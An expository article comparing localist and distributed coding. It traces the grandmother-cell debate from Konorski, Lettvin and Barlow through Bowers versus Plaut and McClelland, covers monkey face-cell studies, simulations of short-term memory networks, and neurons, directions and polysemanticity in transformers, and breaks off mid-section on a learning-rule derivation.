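# Localist and distributed coding: grandmother cells in the brain and monosemantic features in neural networks

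## What local and distributed codes are, and how the argument began

Localist and distributed coding are two ways in which a network of nerve cells or artificial units can represent things. In a localist code, each unit stands for one item. A localist network that knows a thousand words has a separate unit, or a small group of identical units, for each word. In a distributed code, each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Neuroscientists and psychologists have argued since the late 1960s over which code the brain uses. The argument has mostly been about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how artificial networks arrive at their outputs, now face a similar question about language models.

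### Units, activations and vectors

A neuron in the brain receives signals from other neurons and fires brief electrical pulses. Experimenters usually summarize its response to a picture or sound as one number, the firing rate in pulses per second. A unit in an artificial network is far simpler. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation.

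A population response is the list of such numbers for a group of units at one moment. With four units, a photograph of a dog might produce (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.1) and a photograph of a wolf (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0.1). Each list is a vector, or a point in a space with one axis for each unit. The dog and the wolf are close together in that space because the units respond to them similarly.

### One unit per entity, or many to many

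*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) summarizes the distinction as one-to-one versus many-to-many.

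In a many-to-many code, many neurons represent each thing, and each neuron also helps represent many things. If a brain had a thousand interchangeable grandmother cells, seeing grandmother would activate many neurons, but the code would still be local because none of those cells would help represent anything else.

Hinton and colleagues granted that local codes are easier to understand and build, because the wiring mirrors the structure of the knowledge. They favored distributed codes partly because local codes need many units to be precise. To represent the position of a dot on a sheet of paper, a local code divides the sheet into small zones that do not overlap and gives each zone a unit. Locating the dot twice as precisely in both directions takes four times as many units. In a space of k dimensions, precision grows only with the kth root of the number of units.

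In what Hinton and colleagues called coarse coding, large overlapping circles replace the small zones. Each circle still has one unit, and a dot switches on every unit whose circle contains it. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a circle, and a line crosses more edges when the circles are bigger. Precision is therefore proportional to n × r in the plane, where n is the number of units and r the radius, and to n × rᵏ⁻¹ in k dimensions. For a visual feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as precise. The combination of active units becomes far more specific even though each unit on its own becomes vaguer.

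Coarse coding has trouble with two dots that are close together. They switch on overlapping sets of units, and the combined pattern may no longer show where either dot is. The method works well only when few things are present at once, with gaps between them about as wide as the circles. It also suits cases where neighbouring items should have similar effects, because similar patterns tend to produce similar results at later stages of processing.

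Words look like a hard case for a distributed code, because words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "cap", can have unrelated meanings. Hinton and colleagues tested one using units that each responded to a whole set of words, such as all the four-letter words with a certain beginning, so that the active units together identified the one word their sets had in common. Their simulated network had 30 letter units, 20 of these word-set units and 30 units for elements of meaning. After long training on 20 words with randomly chosen meanings, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed one word-set unit, the error rate typically rose a little for several words. With a separate unit for each word, the same damage would have eliminated one word and left the rest unaffected. The simulation is evidence that a distributed code can handle arbitrary pairings of words and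 meanings. It used as many word-set units as a local code would need for 20 words, so the argument that distributed codes need fewer units rests on the calculations that accompanied it.

### Local for letters, distributed for words

Five years earlier, two of the same authors had built a network with a unit for every word in its vocabulary. In *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) wanted to explain why people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately inside a word than on its own. Their model reads four-letter words. The bottom level has inputs for strokes, such as a diagonal line in the lower right corner of a letter. The next level has one unit for each letter in each of the four positions, and the level above that has the word units.

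When the model receives the word "time", the strokes excite the units for *t* in first position, *i* in second, *m* in third and *e* in fourth, and inhibit letter units that do not fit. The four letter units then excite the word unit *time*, which inhibits rival word units and sends activation back down to its own letters. This feedback is how the model accounts for letters being easier to identify in words. At every step, a unit's input is the weighted sum of the activations that support it minus the weighted sum of those that contradict it. Without input, its activation decays to a resting level, which is higher for common words than for rare ones.

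Psychologists usually class this as a localist model, but Plaut and McClelland point out that a representation is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of entities. The word layer is local for words, and the letter layer is local for letters in particular positions. But the word "time" also activates a pattern of four units in the letter layer, and each of those units takes part in other words. The unit for a first *t* is also active for "take", and the unit for a last *e* is also active for "late". By the 1986 definitions, then, the same letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words.

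A neuron can therefore be called localist only relative to a list of the things being represented. A cell that responds to a vertical edge may be a localist unit for edges and one small part of a distributed code for grandmothers. Almost any unit is localist for something if we can define that thing as whatever makes the unit respond. The grandmother cell hypothesis is a substantial claim because it fixes the list in advance as familiar people, objects and words.

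A second difficulty is that local and distributed codes can be hard to tell apart from activity alone. When the input is "blur", the word unit *blur* becomes strongly active, and the unit *blue* becomes partly active because the two words share three letters. An experimenter recording from the word layer would see several units respond to each word and each unit respond to several words, as in a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues conceded that it is hard to distinguish clearly between local units that partly activate their neighbours and a distributed pattern. Anyone can settle the question for the reading model by looking at its connections, but a physiologist recording from a living brain can seldom do this.

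### Gnostic units, grandmother cells and the neuron doctrine

The idea that perception culminates in a single cell is older than the experiments. William James wrote in 1890 of a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness might be attached, and in 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected it in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the modern form of the idea to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 proposed "gnostic units", single neurons that respond to a particular face, hand, facial expression or place. He expected them to be grouped in "gnostic fields", one for each category, and predicted that damage to a field would destroy recognition of that category.

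Konorski extrapolated from three bodies of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific shapes while tolerating more change in position. Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin had shown that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, lose the ability to tell objects apart by sight. Konorski also knew patients with agnosia, who could no longer recognise things such as faces after brain damage. Gross and his colleagues at MIT soon reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces, and Konorski took these as confirmation. Gross was more reserved, because even the most selective face cells usually fire to several faces, though more weakly to some than to others, which suggests that a specialised group of cells codes faces jointly.

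The term "grandmother cell" comes from a tall tale that Jerome Lettvin, who had studied cells in the frog's retina that respond to complex stimuli, told his students at MIT. In it, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in caricature or upside down. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own; he recalls the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to 1967 in his abstract and to about 1969 in his text. The later date is likelier because Roth's novel came out in 1969.

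The story is quite exact for a joke. It has thousands of these cells, so it does not depend on one irreplaceable neuron. The cells all respond to the same thing, however it appears. The operation also separates a particular person from the category she belongs to, a distinction that later users of the term often dropped.

Horace Barlow, a British physiologist of vision, gave the most serious defence of the single neuron. Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, set out five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to sensation. The first is that nervous function is best understood at the level of interactions between cells. Another is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow thought that what a person sees at any moment has too many aspects for one cell to represent, so he proposed a small number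 of "cardinal" cells, named after the church cardinals, who rank below the pope and are more numerous. Later writers on both sides have claimed this intermediate position. Plaut and McClelland date the general rejection of grandmother cells to Barlow's 1972 paper, while Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites Barlow's writing from 2009 to support the claim that such cells exist.

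By then the term had spread. Barlow had used it in 1972 without defining it, and a year later Colin Blakemore wrote of a "great debate" about it. Gross notes that textbooks often used it as a straw man, an absurd extreme that made population codes look sensible. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that nobody ever turned the joke into a proper scientific term. It remained unclear whether a grandmother cell should respond to sight alone or also to a voice or a smell, and whether it stood for a person's own grandmother or for grandmothers in general. She also quotes vision researchers of the period who doubted that such a cell existed but admitted that they had "no good alternative to offer".

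Barwich argues that gnostic units should be distinguished from grandmother cells because grandmother cells belong to a one-way hierarchy from simple signals to whole objects. Gross treats the two as virtually identical, and his historical account supports this view, since Konorski based his proposal of gnostic units on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy.

The alternative arrived in the 1980s with parallel distributed processing, or PDP, a programme that modelled memory, language and perception with networks of simple units whose connection strengths change with experience. Rumelhart, McClelland and their research group set out the programme in the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), which included the chapter on distributed representations. PDP allowed that different parts of the brain do different things. Hinton and colleagues described their codes as local at a global scale and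 global at a local scale. A region may specialise in faces, as Konorski expected of his gnostic fields, and still represent each face by a pattern over all its neurons. Distributed coding became the majority view among neuroscientists and psychologists, and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the localist case against it in 2009.

### Neurons and directions in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token's position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

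The layers contain two sorts of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, and it contains what interpretability researchers usually mean by a neuron. In the simplest design an MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, x, and applies a function f that suppresses negative totals:

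a = f(w · x + b)

Here w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant and a is the activation. The neuron adds a × v to the stream, where v is its list of output weights. So an MLP neuron closely resembles the units of 1986. The entries of the residual stream are the coordinates of a running total. They are not neurons in this sense, because no such function acts on each of them separately.

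A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, adding 0.6 times one neuron's activation to 0.8 times another's gives a number that measures how far the population response extends along that direction. The same method works with thousands of weights, and with the entries of the residual stream. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. According to Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, researchers find that the directions that seem to stand for properties mostly do not line up with neurons, and that many are not at right angles to one another. If every neuron stood for an independent property, these directions would be the neuron axes, which are all at right angles. Many individual neurons also respond to several apparently unrelated things, and interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

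Directions add a complication that the reading model did not have. A property can have its own direction without having its own neuron. The code is then distributed over neurons but may be local if directions count as the units. Anyone who calls a code local therefore has to specify which items are being coded and what counts as a unit. Once both are fixed, the physiologist who records from a patient's brain and the researcher who inspects a language model are both asking whether each item has one unit that stands for it and nothing else, and whether the rest of the system uses the unit that way.

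## The localist position: one unit for each familiar thing

Localists hold that each familiar person, object or word has its own unit, and that strong activity in that unit signals to the rest of the system that the thing is present. Few researchers defend this view. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers names Simon Thorpe, Mike Page and himself. They argue that recordings from single brain cells match what a localist brain would produce. Bowers also argues that a network that has to hold several things in short-term memory at once works better with dedicated units.

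### What makes a unit localist

A localist unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly help to represent anything else, so an observer can interpret its output on its own. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes this definition from a 2009 review by Bowers. Roy also quotes Thorpe, who had already made interpretation the test in 1995. Thorpe wrote that activity in a local unit "can be interpreted directly", whereas a unit in a distributed code has no definite meaning until one knows what the other units are doing.

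According to Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, a localist system identifies a familiar face or word when a single neuron fires beyond some threshold. The neuron can fire more weakly to similar things. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second when someone sees their grandmother and 15 times a second when they see her sister. If the threshold is 30, only the grandmother counts as recognised by that cell.

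Page set out his definition of a localist model in a "localist manifesto" in 2000 and restated it with small changes in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices* (2017). A model is localist for words if every word it has learned has at least one unit that responds maximally to that word. The unit may be a cell, a group of cells that work together or a minicolumn, a narrow column of neurons in the cortex. Page wanted the definition to be strict enough to make the term "semi-localist" meaningless, so a model that lacks such a unit for even one familiar word is not localist for words.

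He objects to "thoroughgoing distributed representation", the view that a model of word recognition should have no word units anywhere. He does not object to distributed representations as such, and a localist model can have them at other levels.

The requirement that some unit respond maximally to each item is easy to meet. If 20,000 units respond at random to 1,000 words, each word will be the one that about 20 units respond to most. The chance that a given word has no such unit is about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, so this random code would nearly always count as localist if maximal response were the only requirement. Page also requires the maximal activation to indicate that the item is present, in whatever sense matters for the task. Whether a code is localist therefore depends mostly on this second requirement, which concerns what later stages do with the unit's output.

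Localists also expect each familiar thing to have redundant units. Page notes that several units for each face would prevent what the psychologist Max Coltheart calls "graceless degradation", in which the death of one unit leaves a person unable to recognize a familiar face.

Roy takes a broader position, counting any cell as localist if its activity has a meaning by itself. This includes visual cortex cells that respond to edges and hippocampal cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. He concludes that the brain uses localist coding widely, from the earliest stages of perception, and points out that neither Page nor Bowers had claimed this. The broader claim is easier to support, but evidence for edge cells does little to show that grandmother cells exist.

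### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Bowers's defence of localist coding depends on distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In the reading model, the unit for "blue" also responds to "blur", but Bowers says it codes only for "blue", because only "blue" activates it past the threshold.

Page makes a similar point using his grandmother and great-aunt, who looked alike. A cell for the great-aunt would respond quite strongly to a photograph of the grandmother but hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. An experimenter could therefore use the cell to tell which of these two photographs was shown, even though it codes for neither person. A cell that carries information about many faces need not help to code them all. Page applies this argument to recordings from monkey face cells that other researchers had taken as proof of a distributed code, and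 reports the same pattern in a simulated localist network.

Plaut and McClelland complain that Bowers never defined "codes for". They suggest that the phrase most plausibly concerns where a system stores its knowledge. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word exists only in the connections between its word unit and its letter units. Removing that word unit would erase this knowledge. The letter units also respond to "time", but none of them stores the fact that it is a word.

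This reading makes the distinction precise but hard to apply to a brain, because an electrode records a neuron's firing, not the knowledge in its connections. Alternatively, we could say that a neuron codes for whatever drives it past the threshold. This is a real test only if researchers find out where the threshold is, which depends on the cells that receive the neuron's signals. If they can instead set it just below the neuron's strongest response, every neuron will code for one thing.

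### Single-cell recordings and the versions nobody held

The recordings that Bowers relies on date back to 1969, when Gross and his colleagues found a hand cell in a monkey. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) recount in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* that Gross was at first nervous about calling it a "hand cell", and that he thought other scientists ignored the work for a decade because they did not believe it. Dozens of studies have since reported similarly selective cells. The best-known example is a neuron in a patient's hippocampus that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Bowers and colleagues think some cells that Nikos Logothetis and others recorded in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex in 1995 are just as selective, although many researchers expect such selectivity only in the hippocampus.

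In a brain that is localist in Bowers's sense, each cell should respond strongly to one familiar thing, weakly to things that resemble it and very little to anything else. Bowers says that recordings from the units of localist models in psychology match a range of recordings from brains. Such a match removes an objection to localist models but is only weak evidence for them, because units in a coarse code also respond to groups of similar things. To choose between the two, we would need to know whether later stages use the weaker responses or ignore them.

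Bowers thinks most critics have been rejecting a different theory. He says nobody ever proposed a neuron for every possible face, scene, sentence or thought, and he had already excluded unfamiliar words and novel faces in 2009. Responding to an example from Plaut and McClelland, he says the theory needs a cell for one particular tulip on a table only if the viewer can tell that tulip from others. In their 2015 paper, Bowers and colleagues add that no advocate of grandmother cells thinks a person would lose a word because a single neuron died. Page doubts that anyone ever meant a cell that switches fully on for one's grandmother and stays silent for everyone else.

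The history supports localists on redundancy, since Lettvin's story already had thousands of mother cells, but it supports them less on graded responses. Gross's *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, which Bowers cites as sympathetic to his version, defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that "responds only to" a highly complex and specific stimulus. A researcher who takes a weak response to a second face as evidence against grandmother cells is therefore applying a published definition. The version with a threshold and graded responses is more plausible but harder to refute.

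### Monkey face cells and unfamiliar faces

Bowers wrote his complaint in response to Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 paper, *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They had recorded from face cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys while the monkeys looked at human faces. They found cells that each responded to a single dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and a pattern over about 200 such cells coded each face. According to Bowers, they found no cell that responded selectively to any one of these faces.

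A face space describes every face by a list of numbers, in this case 50. In the simplest kind of axis code, a cell's firing rate r depends on how far the face lies along one direction in that space:

r = a · x + b

Here x is the list of 50 numbers for the face, a is the cell's preferred axis and b is its baseline rate. Faces that look quite different can have the same a · x, and the cell fires equally for all of them, so its rate alone cannot identify a face. Two hundred cells with varied axes give 200 equations for 50 unknowns, which is more than enough to work out the face even if each rate is a little noisy.

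In their summary, Chang and Tsao presented this as the end of a "long-standing assumption" that single face cells encode individual faces. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, one of the discoverers of the Jennifer Aniston cell, wrote in the same issue of the journal that the result might settle the dispute about grandmother cells in the visual cortex. It is doubtful that researchers had long held the assumption. Rossion and Taubert, who criticised the study that year, called the single-neuron account a straw man that researchers in the field had never seriously considered.

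Tsao also argued in an interview that one might come to recognise any of six billion people, but the brain does not have six billion cells specialised for faces. Bowers answers that the theory needs cells only for the people one actually knows. Someone who knew 10,000 faces and had 1,000 cells for each would need ten million cells, a small part of a human brain.

His main reply is that the experiment used unfamiliar faces, whereas the grandmother cell hypothesis is about how the brain recognises familiar things. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect a monkey to have a cell for a human it has never met, or a human to have a cell for an unfamiliar monkey. When Quian Quiroga and his colleagues looked for selective cells in patients, they deliberately used people and places that the patients knew well. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extend the argument to the whole field in *Researchers Keep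 Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. They say that the main evidence against grandmother cells comes from studies that failed to find cells selective for unfamiliar stimuli.

Bowers is right that the absence of cells for unfamiliar faces does not refute a theory about familiar ones, but unfamiliar faces can still help test it. By Page's argument, the great-aunt cell should also respond to strangers, according to how much they look like her. Its response should be highest at her face and fall off in every direction. An axis cell's response keeps rising along its axis and does not change at right angles to it. An experimenter could tell the two apart by showing many unfamiliar faces that surround a familiar one in face space.

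Human faces probably do not surround the faces a laboratory monkey knows best in face space, so if a cell's preferred face is another monkey's, all the human faces may lie far away on one side of it. The cell's response to human faces would then increase toward the monkey's face and change little in other directions, much as an axis cell's would. A localist cell could therefore look like an axis cell in this kind of experiment, which makes Bowers's reply stronger than he claimed.

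The reply gives no positive reason to think that identity cells exist. Chang and Tsao described a code that distinguishes faces without them, and the same cells might well encode familiar faces in the same way. Localists need to record responses to faces the animal can recognise and show that something changes when a face becomes familiar.

Bowers also endorses Rossion and Taubert's criticism that an experimenter may be able to work out which face was shown from the firing of a group of cells even if the brain does not use those cells to recognise faces. This is a fair objection to the 50-dimensional code, but it applies equally to a cell that responds to one face, because the cell's selectivity does not show that the brain uses it for recognition.

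### When two patterns blend

The computational argument for localist codes starts from short-term memory, which has to hold several things at once. Suppose a network represents four words over the same four units:

| Word | Distributed code | Localist code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1100 | 1000 |
| B | 0011 | 0100 |
| C | 1010 | 0010 |
| D | 0101 | 0001 |

Each distributed pattern identifies its word when it is active alone. But A and B together give 1111, and so do C and D, so the combined pattern doesn't show which two words are present. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem, known as the superposition catastrophe, in 1986. In the localist code, A and B give 1100, C and D give 0011, and every other set of words also has its own pattern.

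How often different pairs of patterns produce the same blend depends on how the units combine activations. Switching on two units out of four gives six possible patterns, and so 15 possible pairs of patterns. If activations simply add, 12 of the pairs give a unique sum, because their shared unit has an activation of 2. The other three pairs share no unit, and they all give the same sum. If each unit can only be on or off, the 15 pairs produce just five blends, and each blend could have come from three different pairs. The catastrophe is therefore a matter of degree. It gets worse as more patterns are active together and as the number of possible patterns grows, and it eases when the patterns overlap less.

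Knowing which words are likely also helps. If a network has been trained only on A and B, it can safely interpret 1111 as A and B. In 2006, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut built a model of short-term memory that recalled lists of letters using distributed patterns, and they attributed its success to a learned bias of this kind towards likely sequences. Bowers and colleagues point out that when C and D appear for the first time, the network will still report A and B. People, however, can repeat new items such as "blip, blap" after hearing them once.

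### Networks that had to hold several words

To test whether this pressure would produce localist units, Bowers and three colleagues trained recurrent PDP networks and recorded from their hidden units, the ones between input and output. A recurrent network feeds the activity of its hidden units back into them at the next step, so earlier items stay active while new ones arrive. Training adjusted the connections until the network recalled the words correctly, without anyone assigning a meaning to the hidden units.

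*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2014) reports that a network trained to hold several words at once developed localist units for letters and words. It learned more of these units when it had to hold more words at once. In the comparison condition, a network that stored one word at a time learned a distributed code in which each unit responded to many words (University of Bristol, *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?*, 2014).

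The 2014 network could not show how localist units deal with new words. In 1995 McClelland and two colleagues had argued that the cortex needs distributed codes to generalise, because a new item then shares part of its pattern with familiar items and benefits from what the network has learned about them. If they were right, a code that was good for short-term memory would be bad for new words, and the second study tested this prediction.

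Its words had three letters, a consonant, a vowel and a final consonant, with ten options for each position and so 1,000 possible words. The network had 30 input units (one for each letter), 200 hidden units and 30 output units. It received lists of one to nine words and had to reproduce them in order. One version learned from a vocabulary of 30 words and another from 300. Training continued until each version recalled lists of six familiar words correctly half the time, about as well as people do. That took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one. Other versions learned the same vocabularies one word at a time.

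After training, the researchers presented all 1,000 words singly and recorded every hidden unit. They scored the selectivity of each unit for each letter. For the letter *k*, the score is

selectivity = (lowest activation for any word with *k*) − (highest activation for any word without *k*)

A score of 1 means that every word with a *k* fully activates the unit and no other word activates it at all. A single exception among the 1,000 words lowers the score.

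| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letters with a unit scoring above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word at a time | 30 words | 81% | None |
| One word at a time | 300 words | 100% | None |
| Lists | 30 words | Almost complete failure | None |
| Lists | 300 words | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 of 30 |

Selective units appeared only when the network learned lists from the large vocabulary. At a looser cut-off of 0.1, that network had 33 selective units, covering 23 of the 30 letters. Bowers and colleagues repeated all the simulations five times and got the same result, with an average of about 12 units above the higher cut-off.

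The network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81% of new words right, so the small vocabulary alone does not explain the failure on new words. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on lists coped with blends by favouring familiar words, as Botvinick and Plaut had proposed. With 300 words, too many combinations could produce the same blend for this to work. Training led to localist letter units instead, and the network no longer had a bias against new words.

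They also tested whether a difficult task and long training were enough to produce localist units, by training networks on single words from the large vocabulary with fewer and fewer hidden units. With only ten hidden units, training took 10 million trials, but no unit scored above 0.5. They then rebuilt earlier models, both their own and Botvinick and Plaut's. Two models that could recall new syllables had 18 and 12 units above 0.5, and one that failed on new letters had none.

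In these networks, selectivity mattered more than sparseness, which here refers to the fraction of units that respond to one item. A typical word strongly activated 20% of the hidden units after training on lists from the small vocabulary and 14% after training on lists from the large one, so even the network with localist units was far from sparse. On this evidence, researchers who argue against grandmother cells because too many neurons fire to each picture are using the wrong measure.

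The researchers also removed selective units one at a time. Words containing the unit's letter then failed about a quarter of the time, and other words almost never did. But the most selective units were not always the most important. Two units responded to the vowel *i*. Removing the one that scored 0.99 had no effect, while removing the one that scored 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an *i*. The researchers suggest that the second unit could compensate for the loss of the first. The letter *x* had only one selective unit, with a score of 0.86, so no other selective unit could compensate for its loss. The network still recalled words with an *x* after that unit was removed, so it probably had a distributed code for *x* as well.

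These results support localist coding of letters, but they do not show that the second network had a localist code for words, because the selective units it learned stood for letters. Like the letter layer of the reading model, these units form a distributed code for words, so the network could handle a new word as a new combination of familiar letters. Bowers and colleagues accept that localist reading models can generalise because words overlap in this way. Their finding is evidence against the claim that generalisation needs units nobody can interpret, but it is consistent with the older idea that items generalise by sharing units.

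The input may also have made localist letter units easier to learn. The networks that learned them, in the second study and in the rebuilt models, all had one input unit for each letter, so their input was already localist. The rebuilt model that failed on new letters had distributed inputs, in which each letter was a pattern over five units, but it also had a vocabulary of only 25 letters. None of these simulations combined distributed inputs with a large vocabulary. That combination would test whether a network can develop localist letter units from input that does not already contain them.

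Bowers and colleagues allow that distributed codes could support short-term memory. Some models store a list in the strengths of connections and reactivate one item at a time. Another proposal is that the patterns for JOHN and PAUL could take turns, each active for a brief moment. In both cases the patterns never blend, so the catastrophe does not arise. If the brain uses either method, it does not need localist units for short-term memory. The researchers also say explicitly that their simulations are not evidence that selective neurons exist. They rely on the recordings for that, and the simulations are meant to explain why a brain would have such neurons.

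Blending cannot fully explain why artificial networks learn localist codes. Bowers reports that some deep networks learn localist units even when trained on one item at a time. In a 1995 experiment, Istvan Berkeley and his colleagues found localist units in small networks whose hidden units had a bell-shaped response, meaning they were most active at a middle level of input. They found none when the hidden units had the usual S-shaped response. The type of unit can therefore affect whether a network learns a localist code, even when the network never has to hold two things at once.

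## The distributed position: knowledge shared across many units

McClelland, who had helped write the 1986 definitions and build the reading model, replied to Bowers in 2010 with David Plaut. They argue that Bowers supports a theory about where the brain stores knowledge with evidence about which neurons fire. They also think he treated one kind of distributed code as the only kind.

### Activity and knowledge

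In parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, knowledge is in the connections between units, whose strengths change only as the network learns. The pattern of activity changes from moment to moment and is the network's interpretation of the current input. The connections determine which pattern each input produces. Bowers had written that PDP codes knowledge "as a pattern of activation", a description Plaut and McClelland reject, saying it confuses the network's knowledge with its activity.

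Activity can be spread across units even when knowledge is local. For example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for the word *blue*, but the knowledge of each word is still in the connections of one unit. Knowledge can also be distributed when only one unit responds selectively. This probably happened with the letter *x* in Bowers's own simulations, where the network could still recall the letter after losing its only selective unit.

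Bowers denied that the letter layer of the reading model is a distributed representation of words, because the pattern over the letters cannot perform the functions of the word unit. Plaut and McClelland call his denial clearly false as a claim about activity, since patterns at different levels need not support the same functions. For example, the retina contains all the information needed to recognise an object by sight, but it can't recognise anything by itself. They think the denial makes perfect sense as a claim about knowledge, because only the word units store knowledge of words.

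If the grandmother cell theory is about knowledge, recordings of selective neurons are weak evidence for it. Better evidence would come from silencing a neuron and all its copies and finding that the animal had lost its knowledge of one familiar thing and nothing else. Likewise, a neuron that responds to many things does not show that knowledge is distributed.

### Sparseness and perplexity

Bowers divided distributed codes into three kinds. In dense coding, many units are active for each item and each unit responds to unrelated things. In coarse coding, many units are active but each responds to similar things. In sparse coding, few units are active and each responds to unrelated things. He thought distributed theories limited sparse codes to the hippocampus and coarse codes to, at most, the motor system and the visual pathway that guides action, and placed dense codes in the pathway that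 recognises objects. He aimed most of his criticism at dense codes.

Plaut and McClelland replace the three kinds with two scales. Sparseness is the fraction of neurons that something activates, and a code is sparser when the fraction is smaller. Perplexity is how unrelated the things are to which one neuron responds. A code can have any combination of the two, including every intermediate degree. Four codes illustrate the extremes:

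| Code | Units active for one item | What activates one unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large overlapping circles for the position of a dot | Many | Neighbouring positions |
| Hidden units of the network that recalled lists from a 30-word vocabulary | Many (about 20%) | Words with no discernible pattern |
| Place cells in the rodent hippocampus | Few | Unrelated places in different surroundings |
| Word layer of the reading model | Few | One word and, more weakly, words spelled like it |

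The hippocampal example comes from Plaut and McClelland. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot, and the same cell can have completely separate spots in two very similar environments. Bowers's three kinds did not include the combination in the last row, where few units are active and each responds to similar things. A localist code with graded responses belongs there, but so does a sparse distributed code whose units each respond to a few related items, so these two measurements alone are not enough to distinguish them.

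A sparse code need not be local, because a neuron can respond to many things even when each thing activates few neurons. If a brain knows m things and each activates a fraction s of its neurons, each neuron responds to s × m things on average. With 10,000 familiar things and 1% of neurons active for each, the average neuron responds to 100 of them. The average falls to one only when s is 1 in 10,000. A similar calculation produced the estimate that a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus, responds to 50 to 150 things. These averages don't show whether the 100 things are all birds or have nothing in common, so perplexity needs a separate scale.

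Bowers and colleagues also distinguish sparseness from selectivity. Their selectivity scale runs from units that respond to one thing to units that respond to a wide range of quite different things, so it combines how many things activate a unit with how unrelated those things are (their perplexity). These two quantities can vary separately. A unit that responds to 200 similar faces is unselective but has low perplexity, while one that responds only to one face and one teapot is very selective but has high perplexity.

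Plaut and McClelland call a neuron's response "multiplex" if the neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Interpretability researchers later called artificial neurons that do this "polysemantic". The word "apparently" matters in both definitions because an observer may have missed what the things have in common. Polysemantic neurons are an obstacle to interpreting a language model unit by unit, but Plaut and McClelland care more about whether a model reproduces the similarities found in the brain's responses. They cite recordings by Kiani and colleagues (2007), in which pictures of natural and man-made objects produced clusters of similar activity patterns in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex. Learned distributed codes contain the same sort of clusters, which can exist whether or not anyone can interpret the individual neurons.

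### Letting the network find its own code

The reading model's designers gave it a unit for each word. In *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, a comment on Page's localist manifesto, Plaut and McClelland object to choosing the code in advance. They would rather specify how a network learns and what it has to do, then see which code it develops. They see no obvious reason why an animal would benefit from having units that match entities meaningful to a researcher.

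Their main complaint is that stipulated representations are compatible with too many results to explain much. One of their examples is that the age at which people learn a word affects how they process it later. Page described a localist system that would show this effect with three new assumptions. Without them, a localist model might well show no effect, so the localist framework is compatible with either result. Someone who trains a network can't adjust its representations afterwards to suit the data. This is a limited advantage, because modellers still choose the input code, the number of units and the training examples. The simulations by Bowers and colleagues show how much such choices can affect whether a network learns localist units.

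Their example of discovery is Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 family-tree network, which learned who was related to whom in two families with the same structure, although the input contained no information about which people were alike. In some runs, individual hidden units came to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family. More often, the meaningful properties corresponded to principal components, the weighted combinations of units along which activity varies most. In the terms used for language models, a property such as generation was usually represented by a direction rather than a single neuron.

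Plaut and McClelland expect the task to determine how sparse the code is. A simple learning rule shows why. Suppose an output unit adds up the hidden activations h with weights w, so that its output is w · h. If the output for one item is wrong by an amount δ, the rule changes the weights by ε × δ × h, where ε is a small learning rate. The output for a second item, with hidden pattern h′, then changes by

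ε × δ × (h · h′)

If units are either on or off, h · h′ is the number of active units the two items share. So what the network learns about one item affects the other in proportion to their overlap.

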